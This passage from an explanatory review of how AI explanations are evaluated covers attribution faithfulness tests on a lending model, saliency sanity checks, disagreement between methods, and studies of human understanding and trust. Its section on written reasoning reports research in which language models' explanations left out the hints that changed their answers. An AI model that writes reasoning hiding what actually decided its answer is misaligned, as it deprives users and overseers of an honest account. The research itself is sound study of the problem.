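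Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the passing score. The notice is supposed to explain why the bank refused the applicant rather than approving her, and to help her see where she fell short. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo propose a procedure that permits such a reference, but they illustrate it with a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. Both references in the table above are also well over the passing score of 2. But even with a reference at the passing score, the main reason for the refusal depends on whether the reference has a higher income or more time in the job than the applicant.

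### Tests that rank explanations differently

Even with a fixed reference, tests of faithfulness can contradict each other. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, regardless of the other factors. Suppose the lender may name only one factor, and researchers test that choice. A comprehensiveness test replaces the named factor and checks whether the risk score falls a lot. A sufficiency test replaces everything else and checks whether the score falls only a little.

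| Factor named | Fall when the lender replaces it | Fall when the lender replaces all the others | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 4 | 9.5 | 2 |
| Heavy use of credit | 4 | 9.5 | 2 |
| Late payments | 3 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 7 | 2.5 |

Comprehensiveness is highest for the credit history and the heavy use of credit, since removing either one removes their whole joint effect. Sufficiency is highest for late payments, because neither of the other two factors has any effect alone. Late payments also have the highest Shapley value, because the joint effect is split equally between the other two. A notice that gave the two reasons with the highest Shapley values would leave out both interacting factors. If the lender had recorded the applicant's use of credit incorrectly, the notice would give her no reason to check that entry, even though correcting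 it would help her most.

Still, deletion is not always the right test. Shanklin and colleagues also consider a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, replacing only one leaves the penalty in place, so testing the factors one at a time makes it look as if neither matters.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. If a lender explains a refusal by citing "late payments", this could mean that the refusal depended on late payments, that late payments would have been enough for a high score, or that they contributed most to the score. Each reading is either true or false of the model, but nobody can test the explanation before choosing one. A lender could choose whichever reading its explanations happen to satisfy. Shanklin and colleagues therefore want evaluators to justify the choice by the explanation's form, the rules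 that govern it and its purpose. In the lending case, they find that these considerations support a reference near the passing score but do not settle how to treat interactions.

### Sanity checks

All these tests assume that the explanation depends on the model at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) examined this assumption for saliency maps, attributions that highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. Researchers had often judged such maps by whether they looked sensible.

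In one check, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the new maps with the original. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. They ran the checks on several networks, including one trained on photographs and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

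The plain gradient, which shows how the output responds to a small change in each pixel, passed both checks. Grad-CAM, which highlights larger regions, also passed. Guided backpropagation failed. This variant of the gradient discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, and its maps stayed the same however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model or training data. People had found the maps convincing because they showed the outline of the object.

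Other methods, such as integrated gradients, gave mixed results. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of the photograph classifier, the outline of a bird was still visible in the method's map, probably because multiplying by the image leaves traces of the picture itself. But positive and negative values had become so mixed up that the correlation with the original map was about zero. Someone looking at the map could easily miss that it had changed.

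*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the check depends on the task. On images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and produced visibly different maps for a random one, so it passed. Its original failure may therefore be partly due to the use of images with a single prominent object, for which trained and untrained networks give similar maps. Passing also proves little, because a map can change with the model and still be wrong. Researchers still use the check as a minimum standard. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports that the maps of a new image classifier changed greatly when its parameters were randomised.

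### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied what happens when people apply several explanation methods to the same output. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used more than one method and 21 had often seen the results disagree. The interviewees worried when the methods differed on which factors mattered most, on their order, or on whether a factor had helped or hurt. They did not mind different numbers, since the methods use different scales.

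Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of top factors that two explanations have in common, so it is 0.6 if they share three of their top five. Rank agreement also requires each shared factor to be in the same position. They compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the factors in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on data about 1,000 loan applicants, which had more inputs. On news texts, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when both used large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two methods that score single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

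Some disagreement is harmless, because the methods answer different questions. Three of them already disagree about the lending formula:

| Method | Income | Missed payments | Years in job | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.3 | Missed payments |
| Gradient times input | 2.0 | −0.8 | 0.6 | Income |
| SHAP, average applicant as reference | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 | Years in job |

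The gradient gives the effect of one more unit of each input, so its ranking of the inputs would change if the bank measured income in thousands of euros. Gradient times input in effect compares the applicant with someone who has no income, no missed payments and no time in the job. Her income therefore counts in her favour, whereas under SHAP it counts against her because it is below average. All three rows are correct. But with a neural network, a method may also approximate the model badly, and disagreement alone does not show which explanation is wrong.

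Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses about how they resolved disagreements, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. A bank would then get fewer conflicting explanations of the same decision, but agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that the usual mathematical requirements for attributions tend to produce similar results. Two methods may therefore agree because they share assumptions, and both may still mislead the bank about the question it wants to answer.

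### What attributions cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a common use of attributions can be no better than guessing. People often infer from a negative contribution that increasing the input would raise the score, or from a zero contribution that the input has no effect. The theorem applies to methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, that have two properties. The first, called completeness, is that the contributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the reference cases. The second is that if the model just adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's contribution depends only on its own effect.

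Suppose the bank's model uses only income, the applicant scores 1.8, and the average score is 3.3. Income's contribution must then be −1.5. But the score could rise steadily with income, or it could dip just above €40,000 before rising steeply. A small raise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt her under the second. Since income's contribution is −1.5 in both, she cannot tell from the attribution which model the bank uses.

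Bilodeau and colleagues treat such inferences as statistical tests. Suppose someone uses attributions to decide whether a model's score rises or falls with income near a given applicant. Specificity is the guaranteed chance of recognising a rising model, and sensitivity the guaranteed chance of recognising a falling one. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 on both, and no rule based only on such attributions can guarantee a better combination.

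The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the reference cases include values outside the range the person is asking about. Most importantly, it assumes that the model could be any of a rich class of functions, including ones made of straight pieces joined together. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but the lending formula does not. Someone who knows that the bank uses a weighted sum can divide the contribution of −0.6 for job tenure by the difference of −2 years and recover the weight of 0.3.

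A guarantee covers the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. For 20 examples per dataset, they varied one input at a time to see how the output responded, and checked whether attributions would have predicted this. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. LIME and the gradient could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. To answer such questions, they recommend running the model many times with changed inputs. The bank, for example, could enter the application again with incomes of €41,000, €42,000 and so on.

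Despite the theorem, SHAP's contribution of −1.5 correctly describes the gap between the applicant and the average, but it is a mistake to read it as advice. How informative an explanation is also depends on what people already know about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that gradients are informative if the model is known to be a polynomial of limited degree with limited coefficients, but not if it could be any polynomial. Even small restrictions on how the model can behave near the case being explained can make an explanation informative.

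### Explanations that change when the model is retrained

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved a different limit in *The Attribution Impossibility* and checked the proof with the program Lean. It concerns rankings of inputs by their overall importance to a model when some of the inputs are correlated. In lending, for example, income and the debt-to-income ratio carry much of the same information, so a model can rely mainly on either and predict about equally well. Which one it relies on can depend on the random numbers used in training.

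The proof is that a faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and the debt ratio first for the other, while a stable ranking has to be the same for both. No ranking can do both unless it ties the two inputs, which leaves them unranked. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 separately trained models. In their experiments, the order of two inputs then flipped less than 1 per cent of the time. Where inputs are equally important, the average shows a tie.

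It is debatable whether an explanation should be stable in this sense. Dembinsky and colleagues deliberately leave it out of their definition of consistency, because different models can reach the same output for different reasons. If retraining makes the bank's model rely on the debt ratio instead of income, a faithful explanation should change too. The average of 25 models describes what such models tend to rely on, which may suit a scientist studying borrowers, but the applicant has a claim to know about the one model that refused her. Even so, the finding by Caraker and colleagues should trouble the bank, since the main reason in its reports may depend on chance.

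### Written reasoning

A language model's written reasoning is harder to test by deletion, because its sentences do not correspond to separate inputs. Researchers can instead plant a hint in the question. If the model changes its answer when they add the hint, the hint influenced the answer, and they can check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested whether models' explanations mention cues that influence their answers. In one version, they added a remark that the user thought a certain answer was correct. In another, they showed the model worked examples in which the correct option was always "(A)". Such cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36 percentage points on 13 tasks. The models usually wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers. The researchers read 426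 such explanations, and only one mentioned the cue.

Later models produce long reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit information that they used. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these models with six kinds of hint, such as an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. These percentages describe models that developers have since replaced.

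These are mostly failures of completeness. Each written step may be correct, but the text leaves out what decided the answer. A loan officer who reads three sound reasons for a refusal cannot tell whether the decision rested on a fourth, unwritten one. The experiments can detect only the influences that researchers thought to plant. However, a model hardly needs to write anything to answer a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint. When a calculation is too long for the model to do without written steps, the answer is more likely to depend on what it writes.

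### Conflicts between qualities

Faithfulness often conflicts with simplicity. If the bank's letter to the applicant names only job tenure, it covers 0.6 of the 1.5 points that separate her from the average. Adding income raises that to 1.1, and all three factors are needed to cover the full 1.5. If the model had sixty inputs, a letter of reasonable length would have to leave out most of them. In KInIT's example, a heat map of two parrots is easy to read but omits the head of one, which also contributed to the classification. A more detailed map shows many pixels that hardly mattered. Speith accepts that translating a technical explanation for laypeople inevitably loses some detail.

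*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) shows mathematically that if a function's outputs are random, any explanation much simpler than the function must contain substantial errors. But a function with a short description has a perfect explanation that is equally short. Trained models are not random, because they have learned regularities in their data. How much accuracy a short explanation of a particular model must lose depends on how simple those regularities are, so the theorem does not determine it.

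Simplicity can also reduce stability. Suppose a second applicant has the same income and payment record as the first but has been in her job for two and a half years. Compared with the average applicant, her tenure contributes −0.45 instead of −0.6, while her income still contributes −0.5. The two full attributions are nearly the same. But if the bank's letters give only the main reason, the first woman will be told that she has not been in her job long enough, and the second that she does not earn enough.

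## Whether people understand the system better

An explanation can be faithful to the model without helping the applicant understand it. She may not know what a debt ratio is, or she may mistake a list of contributions for advice. Understanding is therefore a separate step between the information and the benefit in the chain from method to purpose.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan would skip understanding and work directly on aims such as fairness, because she thinks terms like "understanding" are too vague to help. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, reply that different aims often fail because of the same lack of understanding. For example, an applicant refused by a bank has to judge whether the refusal was reasonable, whether she wants to know if she was treated fairly or to hold somebody accountable, so an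 explanation that helps with one aim may help with the other. Speith and colleagues also think explanations should raise trust only by making people better at judging whether a system deserves it. Checking this requires measuring understanding separately from trust.

### Ways to measure understanding

People who use a system form a mental model of it, a picture of how it works and what it will do. Researchers cannot observe this picture, so they infer it from what people say and do. The simplest way is to ask someone to describe the rule the system follows. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a given input. Under the lending formula, for example, a loan officer might predict the decision for an applicant who earns €30,000, has missed no payments and has been in her job for a year. (She scores 1.8, so the bank refuses.) In counterfactual simulation, people see an input and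 its output and predict what the system will do if the input changes. The officer might see the first applicant's refusal and predict the decision without the missed payment. Researchers can also plant errors and count how many people notice them.

A poorly designed test can make people seem to understand a model when they don't. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that LIME displays a predicted probability, so anyone who sees its explanation of a case can read off the model's answer. People can also do well by ignoring the model and guessing the truth. If the bank's model is usually right, an officer who is good at spotting reliable borrowers will predict its decisions without knowing anything about it. Hase and Bansal therefore used different cases for explaining and testing in their forward test, and chose test cases so that the model was wrong in half of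 them.

Even a good test does not show why someone failed. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) notes that testing whether people can predict a model's behavior does not directly establish whether they understood the explanation. An officer who predicts badly may have misread a clear chart, or read it correctly and found nothing useful in it.

Asking people how well they understand is easier than testing them. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire, developed with 1,440 participants, that asks how well people understand a model's inputs. A bank could use it before building a model and find, for example, that customers think they understand what "income" means but not what "character" means. However, the questionnaire measures only how well people think they understand, and the paper does not present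 it as a test of whether they are right.

### Six kinds of ability

Speith and colleagues propose to treat understanding as a set of abilities. They looked at how philosophy, psychology, education and AI research describe understanding, and found that all of them refer to things a person can do, such as drawing conclusions about similar cases. From this they derived six clusters of abilities. Their own examples concern a system that ranks job applicants, but the clusters apply equally well to the bank:

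| Ability | A task that would test it | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what an output means | Show a score of 1.8 and ask what it stands for | The loan officer, to use the system at all |
| Assessing whether an output is adequate | Mix sound refusals with some that rest on an unacceptable input, and ask which are faulty | The regulator, and an applicant who suspects discrimination |
| Predicting what the system will do | Show new applications and ask which ones it will approve | An adviser who tells clients where to apply |
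| Intervening to get a different result | Ask which change would turn a refusal into an approval, or ask for a repair to the model | The applicant for the change, the developer for the repair |
| Explaining an output or the system | Ask for the reasons for a refusal in the person's own words, then ask about a similar case | The loan officer who has to justify the refusal |
| Designing such a system | Ask for a full specification of a model that meets given standards of accuracy and fairness | The developer of an inherently interpretable model |

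Speith and colleagues found that researchers had already used most of these kinds of tasks. In one evaluation of LIME, participants chose between equally accurate classifiers that relied on different strategies, a task that tests the ability to assess a system. In a study of decision trees by Piltaver and colleagues, participants had to find which values to change to alter a classification, a task that tests the ability to intervene. Speith and colleagues knew of no experiment that tested the ability to design a system. Training a neural network would not count, because the developer does not specify how the network reaches its outputs.

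They arrange the abilities as a pyramid, with recognising at the bottom and designing at the top, because the higher ones tend to be harder. Predicting means reasoning from an input to its result. Intervening means reasoning backwards from a desired result to the change that would produce it, and usually requires knowing which inputs to change. But the order is not strict. A new employee might be able to explain how the formula produced a refusal but not assess it, because she does not know what a sensible lending policy looks like.

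The higher abilities are not always better goals. An applicant who wants to be approved next time needs to be able to intervene on her own application, but she does not need to be able to design a lending model. An auditor who checks the bank for discrimination has to assess the statistics of past decisions and predict that future decisions will follow the same pattern. Researchers also know what to test if they state the ability in advance. For example, a bank can check whether an auditor correctly predicts the approval rates of two groups, which is more specific than checking whether the auditor "understands the system."

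Critics object that people's abilities don't always match their understanding. Someone may understand a system but lack the words to explain it, and someone else may repeat an explanation without grasping it or predict a few outputs by luck. In reply to the first worry, Speith and colleagues accept that abilities may not capture the whole concept of understanding. They think this matters little in practice, since a loan officer who understands a refusal but cannot explain it is no help to the applicant. For the second, they ask for better tests, in which people have to rephrase the explanation or make predictions about many changed cases.

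### Experiments on predicting a model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used an early series of experiments to test whether people understand a simple, visible model better than a hidden one. About 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, the model used either two inputs or eight, and participants either saw its weights or did not. All the groups with a model saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so only the presentation differed. After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for new ones.

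People who saw the weights of the two-input model guessed best. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, worse even than people who saw none. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to ordinary American levels, gave the same results. The eight-input model was fully transparent, so anyone could have calculated its predictions, but the extra information seems to have overwhelmed people.

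The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its predicted price was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected the price less than people who could not. In a later experiment, this difference essentially disappeared when people were told in a note that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the weights had distracted people from its odd layout. Seeing two weights helped people predict the model's output, but people who saw weights were no better at noticing its mistakes, even though assessing is lower in the pyramid than predicting.

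Hase and Bansal tested post hoc and other explanation methods (LIME, three others and a combination of all four) with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted whether neural networks would classify film reviews as positive or negative, or people as earning more or less than $50,000. They made predictions after seeing examples without explanations, and again after seeing explanations.

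Only two of the 20 estimates were statistically significant, and about one would be expected to look significant by chance. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points from an average of 71 per cent. Prototypes, which show a similar past case, raised accuracy on changed inputs by about 10 points from 63 per cent. Combining all the methods did not clearly help. The groups were small, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate benefits.

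One of their failures shows what the explanations lacked. A network had classified a review as positive, and one method explained this with the single word "bittersweet". The students then had to predict the result when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary". The explanation showed that "bittersweet" was enough for a positive result, but not whether the result depended on it, so it didn't help them predict the new result.

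These studies compared methods that differed in many ways at once, whereas *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied only how correct an explanation was. Its 200 participants saw graphs of jagged curves. Each curve had a peak or valley that supposedly determined an AI system's classification, but it also had others of similar size, so participants needed a coloured overlay to find the right one. Depending on the group, the overlay covered 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the right region, and the rest of the overlay fell on the stretch next to it. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted 20 classifications without feedback and described the rule they thought the system used. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

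| Correctness of the overlay | Average accuracy | Participants who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Faithfulness clearly affected understanding, but unevenly. Reducing it from 70 to 55 per cent made little difference, because people's answers were already close to chance at 70 per cent. It was unclear whether understanding differed between 85 and 100 per cent. A developer who raises an explanation method's faithfulness score by a few points therefore cannot assume that users will understand the system better.

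Even a perfect explanation did not ensure that participants understood the system. In the group with fully correct overlays, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 classifications, while most of the others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. In the terms of the abilities-based account, the other 11 could predict but not explain. Some of them may have struggled to put an abstract pattern into words, and others may have learned how to use the overlay without learning how the system decided.

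The study used an artificial task under controlled conditions, without a real AI model. It also had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether a poor overlay is worse than no overlay.

Written explanations from language models may be less useful for predicting what the models will do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave 28 volunteers yes-or-no questions that GPT-4, an older language model, had answered. The volunteers predicted its answer to a related question, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent with the explanation, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance.

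The explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, but they could also mislead. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this as a sign that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth classify this as a persuasive detail distracting from what decided the answer.

They also gave the task to language models acting as judges, whose average accuracy rose by about 15 or 30 percentage points, depending on the judge. The figures are not strictly comparable because the judges could decline to guess. But on the cases that people had also judged, the models' predictions matched people's only about 60 per cent of the time. Researchers who substitute language models for human participants may therefore greatly overestimate how much an explanation helps people.

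### The illusion of understanding

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people read explanations of an AI model and felt that they understood it, but did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases. This is similar to what the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, most people think they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it.

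Hong and Roth's volunteers showed the same gap. Their accuracy rose by two percentage points, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. In Baer and colleagues' study, 59 per cent of the people with fully correct overlays agreed that they understood how the system worked. When the overlays were only 55 per cent correct, 37 per cent still agreed, although the group as a whole did barely better than chance. People's ratings were somewhat related to their accuracy when the overlays were fully correct, and almost unrelated otherwise. Self-reports were therefore least informative when the explanations were poor, which is when a bank would most need to know that people had misunderstood the system.

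Explanations can also give people too high an opinion of a system. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) tested this with systems that answer questions about pictures. The researchers removed the colour from some pictures, so a system trained on colour images lacked information it needed. Participants who read the system's explanations rated its limited abilities higher than did participants who saw only its answers.

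One likely cause is that people overgeneralize from local explanations, a habit that *Explanation Navigator* reports from earlier studies. A loan officer who reads that short job tenure contributed most to one refusal may wrongly conclude that tenure is the model's most important factor, and so believe she understands the model when she understands only that decision. In this model, a single missed payment counts against an applicant as much as having two years and eight months less tenure.

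People can also underestimate how well they understand a system. *Better Together?* (2024) found that explanations helped people understand an AI system but also showed them how much more there was to know, so some rated their understanding as only partial. It cites earlier work in which detailed explanations of a model's workings raised people's test scores but lowered their own estimates of how much they understood. A low rating may therefore come from someone who has learned enough to see the gaps in their knowledge. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that the explanations students rated highly helped them predict the model's behavior better. Asking people whether they understand can show whether they are satisfied with an explanation, but a bank has to test them to find out whether they understand the system.

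### Whether a false explanation can give understanding

Rudin objects that post hoc explanations can be wrong even when readers interpret them correctly. Many post hoc methods explain a complicated model by building a simpler one that imitates it. If the simple model always agreed with the original, the bank could use it instead. If the two sometimes disagree, the explanation is wrong about the original in those cases, and a reader may not know which cases they are. Boris Babic and colleagues go further and conclude that such explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the model better.

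The argument applies to LIME, which approximates a neural network with a weighted sum that the network does not use. But it does not apply to every explanation. "An income of €44,000 would have been enough" is true of the lending formula, even though the sentence could not replace the formula.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that LIME's models work differently from the networks they explain and sometimes disagree with them. He denies that they therefore give little understanding. Scientists deliberately use false models all the time, and people learn from them. The ideal gas law,

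PV = nRT,

relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its amount n and temperature T, with R as a constant. It treats the molecules as if they did not attract each other and took up no space. No such gas exists, and physicists have a more accurate equation. Yet a student who learns the simple law understands something real about why a sealed container bursts in a fire. Philosophers call this kind of useful falsehood an idealisation.

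Fleisher names three benefits of idealisations that he also finds in LIME. First, they make a model simple enough to grasp. Second, they show what does not matter. The ideal gas law does this by leaving out the forces between molecules, and LIME does it by greying out parts of a picture. Third, they bring out one pattern among many. For example, biologists use a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction to explain why vampire bats share food. Both assumptions are far from true, but they remove complications that would hide the long-term benefit of sharing. Similarly, LIME ignores large changes to an application and concentrates on small ones, which are more useful to an applicant.

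These benefits do not prove that an explanation is a good idealisation, because a completely wrong explanation can also be simple and focused. Fleisher grants this and says that explanations, like scientific models, must also predict well and fit the evidence. On his account, an explanation informs people about causal patterns, meaning how changing only one input would affect the output. An idealisation may misdescribe much of the model, but it has to preserve the pattern that people want to use.

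In the lending example, the same false explanation can be a good idealisation for a question about income but misleading for a question about waiting. Suppose again that the bank takes a further 0.3 points from anyone who has both a missed payment and less than three years in the job. The refused applicant now scores 1.5. An explanation that gives only the three original weights is false because it omits this rule. She could still correctly conclude from it that she needs to earn €10,000 more. But she would also conclude that she would otherwise have to stay in her job for another year and eight months, when one more year is enough, because the penalty then disappears and her score rises to 2.1.

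An explanation must therefore identify the causes of the model's outputs as well as match them. Suppose older applicants have usually been in their jobs longer, and an explanation wrongly attributes the model's outputs to age instead of tenure. It might still predict most of the bank's decisions. But an applicant who relied on it would think she could change jobs without lowering her score, when doing so would lower it by 0.6 points. The regulator would also suspect age discrimination for the wrong reason.

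People also need to know where an idealisation stops working. Physicists know when the gas law fails, and nobody who uses it thinks that molecules really take up no space. An applicant who reads that her savings had no influence has no reason to think this is a simplification. For Fleisher's comparison to hold, the explanation has to state the range in which it applies, and someone has to check that it holds there. The bank can check this more easily than a biologist who studies the evolution of bats could, since it can change an application and rerun the model as often as it likes. The applicant usually cannot, so she depends on the bank to check honestly.

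Fleisher's reply refutes the claim that post hoc explanations are useless in principle, but it does not show that the ones in use are good. He acknowledges that successful uses may be rare at present and that methods such as LIME and SHAP often give conflicting results. He also agrees with Rudin that developers have a strong reason to choose an interpretable model when one is about as accurate. They still disagree about how much to expect from post hoc methods where no such model exists. Settling that requires testing particular explanations on the questions people will use them to answer.

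### How the audience's purpose sets the standard

If an explanation can be good for one question and bad for another, there may be no point in asking how good it is in general. Nyrup and Robinson (2022) defend this view in *Explanatory pragmatism*. They regard explaining as communication that aims to give an audience some relevant understanding, and understanding as the ability to draw the conclusions one needs for a purpose. In their example, Mo says he understands his fridge because he can keep food fresh in it. When it breaks, he says he does not understand it. He knows as much as before, but his purpose is now to repair it.

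Nyrup and Robinson's definition of explainability resembles the relational one from Chazette and colleagues, but makes the audience's purpose part of what counts as understanding. To assess a claim that a system is explainable, they would ask who needs the explanation and why, which conclusions these people must be able to draw, what information they need to draw them, and who will provide it.

Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Clinicians wanted to know what data the tool used, how its makers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. They did not want it to explain what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment would be the same. A method that correctly identified the causes would have scored well on faithfulness without giving the clinicians the information they needed.

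Pragmatism also helps with a dilemma described in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026). Explanations that closely follow a model's internals may be of no use to anyone, while those that people find clear and persuasive may have little to do with what the model did. If an explanation's purpose sets the standard for judging it, it must be accurate about whatever its audience will rely on, but it may simplify the rest. For example, a comforting but false explanation would fail an applicant who wants to reapply, because the applicant needs true conclusions about what would change the decision.

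However, somebody still has to choose the purpose. The bank may want fewer complaints, while the applicant wants to find out whether the bank made a mistake. A short letter could reduce complaints without giving her enough information to find out. Nyrup and Robinson's framework does not specify whose purpose should count, but it makes the disagreement visible, because a bank that calls its model "explainable" must now say to whom and for what purpose.

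## Effects on decisions, trust and the finding of faults

A loan officer who understands the bank's model better may not make better decisions. She also has to judge when to follow its recommendations, and an explanation can change that judgment even if she learns nothing about the model from it.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude, and the officer trusts the system if she expects its advice to be good. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, which deserves her trust only if its advice is good. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles, describes a classification that lists reliability, fairness and transparency among the properties of trustworthy systems. The officer may still distrust a system that has all of these properties. Reliance is how she acts on the advice, and it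 can differ from her trust. She may follow advice she distrusts because her manager expects it, or trust the system and still check every file.

Explanations tend to raise trust a little. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), found a correlation of 0.194 between explainability and trust, where 1 is a perfect match. Explainability would then account for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), programmers' trust averaged 3.99 with full explanations and 3.41 with limited or no explanations, and the highest score anyone gave was 5. Neither result shows whether the systems deserved the extra trust.

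Reliance is usually considered appropriate when people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that this standard depends on luck. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records, the system expects both to repay, and only one does. By the usual standard, the loan officer should have followed the advice in one case and rejected it in the other, although nobody could have told the cases apart. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate when the officer follows a system that she can expect to do better than she would, whatever the outcome. An officer who is right 60 per cent of the time should normally follow a system that is almost never wrong, even when it errs.

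Most experiments judge decisions by whether they are correct, because the researchers know the right answers. This works well enough for comparing groups over many decisions, though nobody could reach a perfect score in a task that involves chance.

### How more trust can mean worse decisions

Suppose the system advises the officer on ten applications, and seven pieces of advice are right. She can only approve or refuse, so she decides correctly whenever she follows right advice or rejects wrong advice. Here is how she might do with different explanations:

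| | Right advice followed (of 7) | Wrong advice rejected (of 3) | Correct decisions (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Persuasive explanations | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Explanations that expose errors | 7 | 3 | 10 |

Without explanations, she does better than the system. Persuasive explanations raise her trust so much that she follows all ten pieces of advice. She then makes one more mistake than before, and the bank would get the same decisions from the system alone.

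The same explanations would help a weaker colleague who had followed only four of the seven right pieces of advice and rejected two of the three wrong ones. He made six correct decisions, and if he now follows everything, he will make seven. His accuracy improves although he has become no better at telling good advice from bad. In general, the change in the number of correct decisions is

7 × (rise in the share of right advice followed) − 3 × (rise in the share of wrong advice followed)

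Suppose a system advises people on ten yes-or-no decisions and is right about seven. If an explanation makes people ten percentage points more likely to follow both right and wrong advice, they gain 0.7 correct decisions and lose 0.3, for a net gain of 0.4. When a system is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to improve their accuracy, even an explanation with no useful content. Researchers therefore need to measure separately how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice to find out what an explanation did.

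### Experiments with earlier systems

In an influential early test, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020), people judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Each group had about 100 people. The AI systems were about as accurate as the participants, at 84 per cent on the reviews and 65 per cent on the logic questions, so nobody could do well just by following them. One group saw the system's advice and its confidence level. Other groups also saw explanations, such as highlighted words chosen by LIME or short arguments written by an expert.

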